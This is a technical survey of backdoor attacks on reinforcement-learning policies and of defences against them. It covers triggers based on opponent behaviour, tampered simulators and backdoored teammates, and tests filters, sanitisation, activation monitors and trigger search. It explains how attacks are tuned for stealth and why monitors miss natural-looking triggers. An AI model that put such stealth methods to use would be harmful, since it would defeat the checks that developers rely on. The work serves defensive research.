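At 3%, the policy was noticeably weaker than an unattacked one even before anyone performed the trigger. A careful attacker would choose 1%, which produced almost the same success rate and barely weakened the policy. Someone checking for backdoors therefore can't rely on a backdoored policy playing poorly.

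At 3% injection, Liu and colleagues found little difference between the training statistics of attacked and clean LSTM policies in Pong. A broader comparison, with convolutional policies in all three games, used 1% injection. Returns stayed close to those from clean training, but matches in Surround lasted 1,837 steps on average instead of 1,241, a 48% increase that a developer could notice by comparing against a clean training run. In Simple Push, a small game with continuous movements, 3% injection was effective but not very stealthy, because it lowered the untriggered return from −24.4 to −42.7.

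Idling was one of several triggers that worked. In tests with LSTM policies in Pong, three moves up triggered three moves down 65.1% of the time. Sequences that mixed different moves succeeded much less often, 14.5% of the time as triggers and 22.2% to 24.1% as responses. These figures are rough, because the paper reports 67.3% in one table and 39.7% in another for what looks like the same combination of three idle steps and three moves down.

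A malicious partner can plant the reaction even when other players are present. In a four-player version of Pong, the learner faced one malicious opponent while the other two players behaved normally. The learner responded to 42.1% of triggers, and its return fell from 12.5 to 6.7 at a trigger proportion of 30%. The attack also worked when the malicious player was the learner's teammate. The teammate played badly when the learner failed to respond, so the learner responded to avoid a penalty.

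### Tampered simulators and hostile peers

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) put the attack into the simulator. Many simulators receive actions and return states, while the developer's own code computes the rewards. The tampered simulator occasionally adds a trigger to the observation. If the learner then takes the attacker's chosen action, play continues as though the trigger had never appeared. Otherwise, the simulator replaces the learner's actions with random ones for several steps, which usually lowers its reward, so the learner does best by taking the attacker's action when the trigger appears.

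With triggers in 1% of steps, policies on three simulated robot tasks took the attacker's chosen action, or one close to it, 92.4% to 98.5% of the time, and otherwise performed about as well as unattacked policies. The backdoor also transferred to real robots, one of which accelerated into a collision at an intersection. These triggers were additions to the observation, such as an extra number or a checkerboard pattern. Neither this attack's mathematical guarantee nor the one in *SleeperNets* covers triggers based on an opponent's behaviour. But the SCAB method could be used to plant a backdoor with such a trigger through a simulator that comes with its own opponents, and Liu and colleagues explicitly include embedded opponents in their threat model.

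A hostile peer can also shape the learner's behaviour without any trigger. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies a peer that tries to push the learner into one complete policy of the attacker's choosing, while departing as little as possible from its own normal behaviour. In the paper's warehouse example, the learner buys stock and the peer controls demand, so the peer can change which buying policy pays best. An attacker who can alter both rewards and transitions without limit can always force the chosen policy, but one who controls only a peer sometimes can't. Deciding whether such an attacker can succeed is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. The proof concerns policies without memory in finite games, so it doesn't apply directly to SCAB, but it suggests there may be no simple formula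 for identifying dangerous partners.

### Triggers in team games

A trigger can also come from a teammate. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multiagent Collaborative Systems*, Chen, Qiu and Zhang (2022) had one member of a StarCraft team set off backdoors in the others through its actions. Their attacker runs the team's training and reverses the rewards that follow a trigger. StarCraft units see only what is nearby and teammates often miss the trigger, so the attacker trains a separate policy to perform it when doing so will most change what they observe. This worked well when the malicious agent controlled an influential unit, but did no better than an adapted version of BACKDOORL when the agent controlled one of seven identical marines.

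In *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) retrained only one member of the team. The trigger is an enemy unit moving west, east, west and east again at set distances from the backdoored agent. They report an attack success rate of 91.6% and a 3.7% change in performance when the trigger is absent.

*BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extended this attack by rewarding the backdoored agent for misleading its teammates. In a battle with eight agents per team, a clean team won 95.6% of its matches. With one backdoored member, the team won 93.7% without the trigger and 3.1% with it. Across three maps and three training algorithms, the triggered win rate never exceeded 18.4%. In the matches that Fang and colleagues examined closely, the backdoored agent left the main fight but stayed within its teammates'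 sight, and some of them moved into bad positions as a result. The attack didn't change the other seven agents, so inspecting them wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

### Questions about a policy's origin

A checker should first ask who trained the policy in every round, including any retraining, because Fang and colleagues started with a clean agent and retrained it. For a team, the checker should ask this about each member separately.

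The checker should next list everyone the policy trained against, including downloaded opponents, teammates and any players built into the environment, and examine those that are still available. Liu and colleagues concede that their partner needs more than a plain neural network, because it has to track its losses and switch between behaviours, so the checker should look closely at any extra code that does this. Match recordings could also help. If a partner repeatedly pauses, plays on for a few steps and then starts losing on purpose, its behaviour is much like that expected under SCAB.

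The checker should also ask which simulator the developer used, in which version, and whether anyone can read its code. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators because their code can be inspected, though they warn that reading it may not reveal everything. If a trusted simulator of the same game exists, the developer can run the same actions from the same states in both and check whether the results differ by more than normal randomness would explain. A few trials could easily miss the tampering, since in one of the robot tasks the simulator replaced the learner's actions in only 0.3% of steps.

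## Why filters for unusual observations miss ordinary behaviour

A downloaded policy often comes with no record of who trained it or against whom. A developer who uses one anyway can monitor its observations during play. An *out-of-distribution filter* compares new observations with a sample of normal play and raises an alarm when they differ too much. It needs neither access to the policy's weights nor knowledge of the trigger. It is well suited to detecting patch triggers, because the game itself would never produce them. How well it detects an opponent trigger depends on whether it scores single observations or sequences, and on how often normal opponents perform the trigger by accident.

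### How a filter decides what is normal

To build a filter, the developer records normal matches and fits a statistical model to the observations. The filter then gives each new observation a score for how badly it fits the model. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight ways of doing this on a simulated moon lander whose observations consist of eight numbers. One of the simplest is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

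*z* = (*x* − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ (*x* − μ),

where *x* is the new observation, μ is the average normal observation, and Σ is a matrix recording how the eight numbers vary together. The small term λ*I* keeps the calculation stable. Other filters estimate how densely normal observations cluster around *x*, or train a network to compress and reconstruct normal observations and use its reconstruction error as the score. A further group predicts the next state from the current state and the policy's action, and scores the prediction error.

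The developer also has to choose the score at which the filter raises an alarm. Without examples of the trigger, the developer usually decides how many false alarms are tolerable and sets the threshold using only normal play. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a later comparison of fifteen detectors, set nearly all the thresholds at the 95th percentile of normal scores, so about 5% of normal steps raised an alarm.

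A false-alarm rate of 5% per step is acceptable for comparing detectors but far too high for use in matches. A 60-step match would have three false alarms on average, and if the alarms were independent, 95% of normal matches would have at least one. To keep false alarms to 5% of matches, the filter could reject only about 0.09% of normal steps. A threshold that strict can make the filter miss real anomalies or detect them late. One detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* set its threshold at the highest score from held-out normal play. It was the best of the eight at ranking abnormal steps above normal ones, yet it took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, when only 334 steps remained after the fault began.

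Researchers therefore usually report AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a detector gives a random abnormal case a higher score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC can still be misleading, because scores often drift during a match even when nothing is wrong. One detector's average AUROC in *OOD-RL-Bench* fell from 0.901 to 0.539 when Mittag and colleagues compared abnormal steps with normal steps from the same point in the match. Anyone testing a filter on an opponent trigger should make the same comparison, because Wang and colleagues placed the trigger at the start of the match in three of their four games, and a filter could appear to detect it just by recognising the opening.

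### Triggers that the environment can produce

*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) defines two kinds of trigger. An *in-distribution trigger* is a pattern in observations that the environment can produce, while a *simple trigger* is a pattern in observations that it cannot produce. By these definitions, patch triggers are simple and opponent triggers are in-distribution.

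They planted triggers of both kinds. In Atari Boxing, one simple trigger scrambled the numbers in the game's memory and the other greyed out a corner of the screen. The policies averaged 52 without the triggers, and −66 and −60 with them.

Their main in-distribution example is LavaWorld, a grid that the policy must cross to reach a green square without stepping in lava. A line of lava with one gap runs across the grid, and three extra lava squares appear in varying places. The trigger is a cross or T formed by the extra squares and the line. When this pattern appeared during training, the policy earned a reward only by walking into it. After 40 million frames of training, the policy reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the pattern and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 with it.

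Another example is closer to an opponent trigger because it depends on the other players' positions. In Pursuit, four pursuers cooperate to surround an evader that moves at random. Ashcraft and Karra retrained one pursuer to seek positions one step away from completing the capture and penalised it for completing one. Its average reward settled at around 250, and they inferred from this that it often got into position and then held back. They don't report how many captures the team made before or after the retraining.

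Ashcraft and Karra hypothesised that in-distribution triggers would be harder to detect because detectors typically look for anomalies. They did not run a detector on their policies to test this.

### Possible observations and common ones

"In distribution" can mean either *possible* or *common*. The definition based on Ω uses the first meaning, while a filter estimates what is common from a sample of normal play. A trigger inside Ω may therefore still set off a filter if it is so rare that it never appeared in that sample.

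The trigger in Pursuit is a position one step short of capture. Every successful capture passes through this position, so a filter that rejected it would raise alarms during normal play. But the retrained pursuer holds back in every normal game, so anyone who counted captures would notice.

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, define in-distribution triggers more narrowly. The trigger must fit in with what a user expects to see, but its conditions must be extremely rare unless an attacker creates them. Their example is a missing tile in the wall of the Atari game Breakout, which a published method for cleaning observations failed to remove. The image looks like normal play, but they note that the game's mechanics never produce it. Under Ashcraft and Karra's definition, it would be a simple trigger. Readers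 therefore need to know which definition is being used to interpret a claim that a defence works on "in-distribution triggers".

A filter that scores one observation at a time is unlikely to detect a trigger that consists of an opponent standing still. In any single frame, the opponent's position and posture also occur in normal play. Only their repetition is unusual, and that isn't visible in one frame. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) separates *instant* triggers, which last one step, from *sequential* ones, which last several. But even an instant trigger can pass the filter if it resembles normal behaviour. For example, a filter set to reject the most unusual 1% of traffic readings would have accepted the crash trigger in *Stop-and-Go*, because it lay well within the normal range.

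Research on sensor faults provides a close parallel. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues replaced the lander's observations with real ones from up to ten steps earlier. The lander had just produced each of these observations, so detectors that scored single states had nothing unusual to detect. The best of the eight detectors, which used predictions of the next state, reached an AUROC of only 0.697. To catch 95% of the delayed observations, it would also have flagged 84.6% of normal ones. Random noise and missing readings were easier to detect, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. The newer detector in the later comparison did no better on delays, scoring about 0.68 on the lander and on a simplified Breakout.

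### An illustrative calculation for a still opponent

A simple example shows how rare a trigger has to be. Suppose normal opponents stand still in 15% of steps, and the trigger is four still steps in a row. A match lasts 63 steps, so it contains 60 overlapping four-step windows. Whenever the trigger occurs, the policy's chance of winning falls by 33 percentage points, roughly the drop that Wang and colleagues measured in You Shall Not Pass. The other numbers are illustrative.

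If the opponent is still for 15% of the match and each step is independent of the one before, the chance that a given window matches the trigger is 0.15⁴, or about 0.05%. But a player who has just stood still is likely to stay still for a moment. If stillness continues from one step to the next with probability 0.8, the chance becomes 0.15 × 0.8³, or about 7.7%, even though the opponent is still for the same 15% of the match.

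| | Independent steps | Stillness continues with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Windows that match the trigger | 0.05% | 7.7% |
| Normal matches that contain the trigger | About 3% | About 67% |
| Fall in win rate during ordinary testing | Just under 1 point | About 22 points |

The 67% figure accounts for matching windows coming in clusters, since a long pause contains several. Treating the windows as independent would give 99%, which overstates how often the backdoor activates.

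If the steps are independent, ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the backdoor, because its whole effect on the win rate is smaller than the typical chance variation of about 1.6 percentage points over 1,000 matches. A checker would need about 28,000 matches with each policy to expect a gap of two standard errors between this one and an otherwise equal benign one. If the stillness is persistent, a hundred matches with each would probably be enough.

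A checker who already suspected that the trigger was an opponent standing still could do much better by sorting the matches by whether the opponent paused. If steps are independent, about 26 of 1,000 matches would contain a four-step pause, and the policy would win about 4 of those instead of the expected 13. But a checker who sorted the same matches by thousands of possible triggers would find gaps that large by chance.

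A filter's usefulness also depends on how rare the trigger is in normal play. A filter that flagged every still step would raise an alarm on 15% of normal steps. One that flagged four still steps in a row would catch every trigger and, if steps were independent, interrupt only 3% of normal matches. If still steps tended to follow one another, it would interrupt two thirds of normal matches, but in that case ordinary testing should already have exposed the backdoor.

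The more natural the trigger behaviour, the more often honest opponents will set off the backdoor by accident, so the attacker needs a trigger that is possible but rare. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report how often normal opponents perform their trigger. A developer who builds a backdoored policy to test a filter should measure this rate, because without it nobody can tell how hard the test was.

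Liu and colleagues' counts of the response in normal play are weak evidence that pauses in real games tend to continue once they start. In Surround, four idle steps in a row occurred at a rate of 0.7% and eight in a row at 0.09%. If each group of four were independent, eight in a row would occur only about 0.005% of the time, one-eighteenth of the observed rate. The two figures may come from separately trained policies, so they don't measure persistence directly.

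The trigger must also be rarer when matches are longer or each activation does more damage. If steps are independent, the same opponent would perform the trigger by accident in about 40% of Boxing matches, which last 1,200 steps. The response in that game was only four idle steps, so an attacker could tolerate many accidental activations. A backdoor that makes a humanoid fall over and lose the match needs a much rarer trigger.

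A filter can miss a trigger even if the trigger is rare. Suppose an opponent chooses independently among six equally likely actions. There are 1,296 possible four-step sequences, each with a probability of about 0.08%, so a filter that rejected rare sequences would reject all of them. An attacker could choose a mixture of moves that hardly ever occurs by chance but looks like any other sequence. Getting the policy to learn it is difficult, since mixed sequences worked much less often than simple ones in Liu and colleagues' tests. Standing still is easier to learn partly because it is a simple pattern, which also makes it easier for a filter to find.

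### Filters that score sequences

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) argued that existing detectors paid too little attention to time. Most tests used disturbances that a detector could recognise from a single step, and most alarms depended on one score at a time. Their alternative, DEXTER, uses the last ten steps. It treats each number in the observation as a separate time series and computes hundreds of statistics from it, such as its peaks and how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. It splits the data at random values until each point is alone, which tends to take fewer splits for unusual points. DEXTER averages the scores across all the numbers in the observation.

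An extended version, DEXTER+C, adds up the evidence over time:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *A*ₜ − *Ā*).

Here *A*ₜ is DEXTER's score at step *t* and *Ā* is its average in normal play. Slightly high scores that would each pass a filter can therefore add up and trigger an alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues chose the threshold so that the running total would exceed it in only 1% of normal episodes. A false-alarm rate per episode is more useful to a developer than one per step, because it shows how many matches the filter would interrupt.

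In the simplest test, the observation was a single stream of random noise. At some point, each value began to depend on earlier ones, while the strength of the noise stayed the same. A still opponent likewise changes how successive readings relate to each other. A leading detector based on one-step predictions scored 0.51 and 0.50 in the two versions of this test, which is chance level, while DEXTER scored 0.89 and 0.83. DEXTER+C raised an alarm after 20 and 28 steps on average. The one-step detector never did so within the 200-step limit, even with the same method of accumulating evidence.

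DEXTER did less well when similar noise disturbed the movements of a simulated robot arm, scoring between 0.51 and 0.70. It also considers each number separately, so it can miss a change in how two numbers relate. A motionless opponent affects all of its joint readings, but averaging could hide a trigger that affects only a few, such as the bent left arm that Wang and colleagues also used.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced the hundreds of statistics with two. One is the average over the window. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones:

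*k* = *s* · exp(−*d*/σ²),

where *d* is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and each earlier value in the window, and *s* and σ set the scale. They report that this was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than strong existing detectors and needed about 600 times less computation. It also looks well suited to a still opponent. If a reading doesn't change during the window, *d* is zero and *k* takes its largest possible value. Whether that triggers an alarm depends on how often the same reading stays constant in normal play.

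The later comparison by Mittag and colleagues includes their own detector, ACTI, which also uses information over time but takes less computation, scoring a step in about 1.7 microseconds compared with a median of 18 milliseconds for DEXTER. ACTI scores how well learned models predict each change of state, both forwards and backwards, and averages the scores over the last 20 steps. In tests at medium severity, lengthening the window from 1 step to 20 raised the average AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but increased the average delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. A simpler version that only predicts forwards worked about as well and raised alarms sooner, so they recommend it.

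A prediction model could react to a still opponent because the opponent's behaviour is part of the dynamics the model learns. If the model was trained only on opponents that keep moving, it will predict movement and be wrong at every step of a pause. These errors will be less informative if normal opponents also pause. ACTI reached an AUROC of 0.988 with a humanoid, but the humanoid had no opponent, and the faults were noise, missing readings, shifted readings and jammed joints. The papers that introduced the sequence detectors described here did not test them on opponent triggers, so the case for using them rests on analogy.

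These filters might also be too slow. Liu and colleagues' trigger and response together take eight steps. DEXTER+C needed about 20 steps to detect an anomaly even in its simplest test, and ACTI took 11 on average across all severities. In contrast, Wang and colleagues' humanoids took at least 40 steps on average to lose, which would leave a supervisor some time to intervene.

An alarm from any of these filters means only that the opponent has done something unusual, and a beginner or an honest player with an unfamiliar style could also cause one. A detector has to examine the policy itself to determine whether it is reacting to a trigger. *BehaviorGuard* does this by monitoring the policy's behaviour. Vyas and colleagues monitored a policy's internal activity in LavaWorld and detected 92% of the episodes with a trigger, with false alarms in 3% of normal ones.

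## Why cleaning the observations leaves the trigger in place

Sanitisation alters every observation before the policy sees it, to delete any trigger it might contain. The developer doesn't need to know whether a trigger exists or what it looks like, and doesn't have to decide what to do when a filter raises an alarm. Sanitisation can remove a patch trigger almost perfectly, but it has no good way to remove an opponent trigger, because that trigger consists of the same readings the policy needs in order to play.

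### Projecting observations onto normal play

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a sanitisation method for users who have downloaded a policy but lack the resources to retrain it. The method assumes they can run the policy somewhere free of triggers, as a car owner could test a self-driving car for a few days in an enclosed facility.

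The user runs *n* clean episodes and takes one observation *s* from each. An observation is a list of *D* numbers, or a point in *D*-dimensional space. The points rarely spread out in every direction, because some numbers never change and others always change together. To find the directions in which they do spread, the user computes the matrix

*M* = (1/*n*)(*s*₁*s*₁ᵀ + … + *s*ₙ*s*ₙᵀ)

and its eigenvectors. These are perpendicular directions, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how much the observations vary along it. The *d* directions with the largest eigenvalues make up the *safe subspace*. During play, the policy receives *Ps* instead of *s*, where

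*P* = *u*₁*u*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*u*₂ᵀ + …,

with one term for each of the *d* directions. This projection keeps the part of the observation that lies along the safe directions and deletes the rest. It leaves the policy's weights alone, so the user doesn't need access to them.

The user has to choose *d*, usually by looking for a sharp drop in the eigenvalues. In a version of Boxing where the policy reads 32 numbers from the game's memory, the drop came after the 24th. In Breakout, where the policy sees four 84 × 84 images (28,224 numbers), it came near the 20,000th. Setting *d* too small deletes information the policy needs, and setting it too large keeps directions that a trigger could use.

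### The theorem and its assumption

Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on how much return the sanitised policy can lose. Let *V*\* be the expected return of an optimal policy when there is no trigger, and *V*ₛ that of the sanitised policy under attack. With probability at least 1 − *p*,

*V*\* − *V*ₛ ≤ *L*√*r* / (1 − γ)² + ε.

Here *r* is the total variation in clean play along the deleted directions, and *L* limits how quickly the policy's action probabilities can change as its observation changes. The term with √*r* is the price of deleting some genuine information, and more data cannot reduce it. The term ε comes from estimating the safe subspace from a finite sample. To achieve a given ε, the user needs

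*n* ≥ *c* · *d* *B*² *L*² *K*⁴ λ₁² (*D* + log(2/*p*)) / (*g*² (1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

clean observations. In this formula *c* is a constant, *B* limits the average size of a triggered observation, *K* describes how often clean observations take extreme values, λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, and *g* is the gap between the smallest eigenvalue kept and the largest one deleted.

Bharti and colleagues summarise the number of observations required as O(*D* / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)), so halving the error takes four times as many. The formula is a poor guide to the number needed in practice. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the largest possible return is 100 when γ = 0.99. For Breakout, the formula then gives about 2.8 trillion observations for an error of 1, ignoring constants. The experiments used tens of thousands in Breakout and about two dozen in Boxing.

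The theorem assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace. Within that limit, the attacker can choose any trigger and even adapt it to everything that has happened so far. If *f* is the trigger, then *P*(*s* + *f*) = *Ps* + *Pf* = *Ps*, because *Pf* is zero. The policy therefore receives the same input as it would without the attack.

Two further assumptions exclude opponent triggers. First, the backdoored policy must play optimally in every situation that clean play can reach, so it can misbehave only outside that region. Second, the trigger must change only what the policy sees, while the game continues from its true state. An opponent who stands still changes the state itself, so the projection has no clean observation to restore. Bharti and colleagues describe triggers made of an opponent's actions as a different setting from theirs.

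### An example with four numbers

Suppose a policy observes its own position, its opponent's position, its opponent's speed and a spare number that is always zero in clean play. Suppose the first three vary independently and the opponent's speed averages 0.8. The safe directions then correspond to the first three numbers. To handle averages other than zero, the user subtracts them before projecting and adds them back afterwards.

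| What happens | Observation | After deleting the spare number's direction | After also deleting the speed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent moves normally | (3, 7, 1.2, 0) | (3, 7, 1.2, 0) | (3, 7, 0.8, 0) |
| The attacker writes a patch into the spare number | (3, 7, 1.2, 255) | (3, 7, 1.2, 0) | (3, 7, 0.8, 0) |
| The opponent stands still | (3, 7, 0, 0) | (3, 7, 0, 0) | (3, 7, 0.8, 0) |

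Projection removes the patch completely and loses nothing useful, since the spare number never carried any information. Bharti and colleagues' Boxing experiment was similar. One byte of memory was always zero in clean play. Their trigger set it to 255, and the backdoored policy responded by walking up to its opponent and taking punches without fighting back.

Cleaning does not change the observation of a still opponent. A speed of zero is one value of a quantity that varies in normal play, so it lies inside the safe subspace.

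Deleting the speed direction as well would hide the pause, but every opponent would then appear to move at 0.8, so the policy could not tell a charging opponent from a motionless one. If speed has a standard deviation of 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the theorem's limit on the lost return is 5,000*L*, which is informative only if *L* is below 0.02.

Bharti and colleagues wrote their algorithm for the case where the averages are zero, though they note that it extends to other cases. If a user applied it unchanged to these numbers and deleted speed, every opponent would appear to have a speed of 0, and the backdoor would be active for the whole match.

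A policy with memory could also detect the pause without a speed measurement, because the opponent's position would stay at 7 at every step. For policies that receive several recent frames at once, projection tends to preserve stillness better than movement. Successive positions mostly rise and fall together, so the direction with the most variation is close to (1, 1, 1, 1). A still opponent at (7, 7, 7, 7) lies along (1, 1, 1, 1). If the user kept only that direction, an opponent moving through 6, 7, 8 and 9 would appear to stand at 7.5 in all four frames.

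The remaining option is to hide the opponent entirely. Gleave and colleagues' runner did well when its readings of the opponent were held constant, but that opponent barely blocked it physically. A runner facing a competent blocker would presumably need to know where the blocker is.

### Tests on patch triggers

Sanitisation works well when its assumption holds. Chen and colleagues, who later proposed the search method Plan2Cleanse, retested sanitisation on Atari policies with a 3 × 3 patch trigger, using 12,000 steps of clean play. They ended each Pong match at the first point, so scores ranged from −1 to 1.

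| Game | Patch present, no defence | Patch present, sanitised | No patch, no defence | No patch, sanitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.033 | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.973 |
| Breakout | 16.25 | 21.46 | 22.93 | 21.46 |

The sanitised scores are the same with and without the patch, as the theorem predicts when projection deletes the trigger exactly. But this may be partly an artefact of how the team ran or reported the tests, since BIRD, a defence that retrains the network instead of changing its input, also has identical scores in both conditions.

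The *BehaviorGuard* tests were less favourable. In Breakout, sanitisation raised the triggered score from 33.1 to 220.7 but cut the normal score from 445.3 to 212.2. It also cut the normal score by about 46% in Seaquest and 61% in Space Invaders. One possible reason is that the clean sample was too small. The researchers estimated the subspace from only ten episodes for their timing comparison, and if they did the same here, those episodes may not have covered the variety of a full game. Chen and colleagues stopped Breakout after 550 steps, when most of the wall was probably still standing, so a small sample could cover more of what the policy would encounter.

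Projection is also slow for images. In Breakout, *P* has almost 800 million entries, and applying it directly takes that many multiplications per step. In the *BehaviorGuard* timing tests, 1,000 episodes took about 77 minutes with sanitisation and about 14 minutes without, after about 56 minutes of preparation.

### Triggers partly inside the safe subspace

A trigger can also lie partly inside the safe subspace. In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) studied such triggers in a policy that manages a mobile-phone network. The policy observes eight measurements, such as signal strength and error rates, over 20 time steps. The researchers planted backdoors with four published methods: TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL (which poisons only the steps where it matters most) and Q-Incept (which adds false experiences to the learner's stored data).

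They first deleted any part of the trigger that lay inside the safe subspace, and projection then recovered all of the lost return for every method. That result is close to guaranteed, because they had built the triggers to satisfy the assumption. They then let the trigger alter the measurements that the policy relies on:

| Attack | Length of the trigger's outside part, relative to the whole | Lost return recovered by projection | Lost return recovered by an autoencoder |
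|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The second column gives the length of the trigger's outside part as a percentage of the whole trigger's length. The inside and outside parts are perpendicular, so their percentages don't add up to 100%. When the outside part is 67.4% as long as the whole trigger, the inside part is about 74% as long, and projection leaves all of the inside part in place. An opponent trigger made entirely of ordinary readings would score 0% on this measure.

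The clean sample must also be free of the trigger. When Uddin and colleagues contaminated 10% of it with the trigger, projection's recovery against BadRL fell from 99.9% to 0%, because the trigger's directions had become part of the safe subspace. With an opponent trigger, the sample can be contaminated without tampering, since honest opponents sometimes pause too.

The autoencoder in the last column is a network trained to reconstruct clean observations from compressed versions of them. Unlike a projection, it can learn which combinations of readings occur. It might therefore replace a very rare opponent trigger with the most similar normal behaviour. But the policy would then be reacting to a moving opponent while the real one stood still. Uddin and colleagues did not test the method in a game with an opponent.

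### The missing tile in Breakout

Vyas and colleagues used Kiourti and colleagues' method to plant their missing-tile trigger in a Breakout policy, and tested sanitisation against it. For comparison, they also tested sanitisation against a white square in the corner of the screen. Sanitisation removed the square, and the policy scored higher than it had in clean play.

Sanitisation did not help when the trigger was the missing tile. The policy's score stayed low at every number of clean samples tested, up to about the number that had worked for the white square. Changing the number of safe directions made little difference either. The score improved slightly above 25,000 directions but had not recovered by 28,000, which is nearly all of them. The method also reportedly took several days to run, longer than training the policy. That is far slower than in the *BehaviorGuard* tests, so the running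 time evidently depends a lot on the implementation and hardware.

Vyas and colleagues conclude that the trigger lay inside the safe subspace. This is likely because the ball knocks out tiles during normal play, so the pixels where a tile sits vary between clean frames, and the safe subspace has to include that variation. Clean play never produces that particular gap in an otherwise intact wall, but a linear projection does not remove a combination of missing tiles just because it never occurs in clean play.

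This is the closest published test to an opponent trigger, but it used a single-player game. The Boxing and Pong tests involved opponents, but their triggers were changes to the game's memory or the screen. Studies that tested defences against opponent triggers left sanitisation out. *BehaviorGuard* reports no sanitisation scores for competitive games and describes sanitisation as limited to single-agent settings. Guo and Huang (2026) excluded it from *PolicyGuard* because they considered it inapplicable.

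The case against using sanitisation on opponent triggers is therefore an inference, though a strong one. Projection onto the safe subspace leaves any observation already inside it unchanged, so the only empirical question is whether observations of the opponent's behaviour lie inside it. To test this without knowing the real trigger, a checker can have an opponent stand still, or perform some other suspect action, and measure how much the projection changes the observations.

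### Monitoring the network's activations

To respond to a trigger, a backdoored policy must process it differently from a normal scene. Vyas and colleagues therefore looked for signs of the trigger in the network's *activations*, the numbers its neurons produce while it chooses an action. For this they moved from Breakout to LavaWorld, where the trigger is a cross of lava squares.

They trained a benign policy and a backdoored one for 60 million frames each, and both succeeded in about 95% of episodes without the trigger. They then recorded 256 neurons at 3,682 moments when the goal was in view and 3,219 when the trigger was. Some neurons' activations differed significantly between the two sets at the 5% level under a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of values tends to be higher than another. Several neurons responded more strongly to the trigger than to the goal.

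The comparison is weaker evidence of a backdoor than it may seem. A goal and a cross of lava look different, so a benign network would probably also respond differently to them, and Vyas and colleagues do not report that control. They also don't mention correcting for the number of tests. Without a correction, about 13 of the 256 neurons would pass a 5% test by chance.

Their detector provides better evidence, because they built it using only clean play. It has four steps:

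1. Record the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes.
2. For each neuron, find a low and a high limit that its activation rarely crosses, such as the 2nd and 98th percentiles.
3. In a new episode, count the activations that fall outside their limits.
4. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold.

The researchers tried nine pairs of limits, each with 80 thresholds. The 2nd and 98th percentiles gave the best result, an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines the share of triggered episodes detected with the share of alarms that are correct. The highest AUROC was 0.98 according to the results section but 0.96 according to the introduction. Finding the best setting required triggered episodes, which a real user would not have. However, most of the nine pairs had an AUROC above 0.95, so the choice of limits probably matters little.

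The F1 score is consistent with a test in which half the episodes contained the trigger, but triggers would be much rarer in real use. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, the detector would raise about 33 false alarms for every correct detection, at the reported rates of 92% detection and 3% false alarms. The threshold also depends on episode length. With limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles, about 4% of activations in normal play fall outside them, so a longer match produces a higher count even without the trigger.

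The detector needs the network's weights, or at least a way to read its neurons while it runs. Vyas and colleagues assume the user has the weights, which is realistic for a downloaded policy. The checker in Chen and colleagues' setting does not have them and so could not use the detector.

Vyas and colleagues did not test their detector on opponent triggers, and evidence from other work is mixed. Yang and colleagues' LSTM carried a lasting trace of its trigger, but that trigger was a coloured patch. Yue Wang and colleagues' traffic triggers came from another driver's behaviour, and activation clustering failed on them. That failure does not rule out Vyas and colleagues' detector, because activation clustering looks for a separate group within the training data, while their detector compares new activations with clean play.

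Tests of the detector on an opponent trigger should also include a benign policy, because its activations might change just as much when its opponent suddenly stops.

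## Searching for the trigger by playing against the policy

Filters, sanitisation and activation monitors deal with a trigger only when it appears during play. A checker with a simulator can instead search for one before anyone uses the policy, by playing against it and trying different opponent behaviours until one makes it fail. This requires no access to the policy's weights. The trigger can also look like ordinary play, because the checker judges each sequence of actions only by how the policy plays afterwards.

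Once the checker freezes the suspect policy, its opponent faces a single-player problem. Chen and colleagues write the goal as finding the opponent actions *a*₁, …, *a*_T that maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ *r*ₜ⁻ ], with *r*ₜ⁻ = −*R*(*s*ₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *R* is the suspect's reward and *b*ₜ is the suspect's own action. The opponent therefore gains whatever the suspect loses. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversarial policies on much the same principle, but their adversary kept acting for the whole match. A search for a backdoor tries a short burst of actions.

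### Training an opponent to find the trigger

Guo and colleagues published the first such search, PolicyCleanse. It trains an opponent through repeated short matches:

1. The opponent acts for *N* steps and earns the negative of the suspect's reward at each one. *N* is 40 for ants and 10 for humanoids.
2. The opponent then stays idle for 50 steps while the program adds up the suspect's negated reward.
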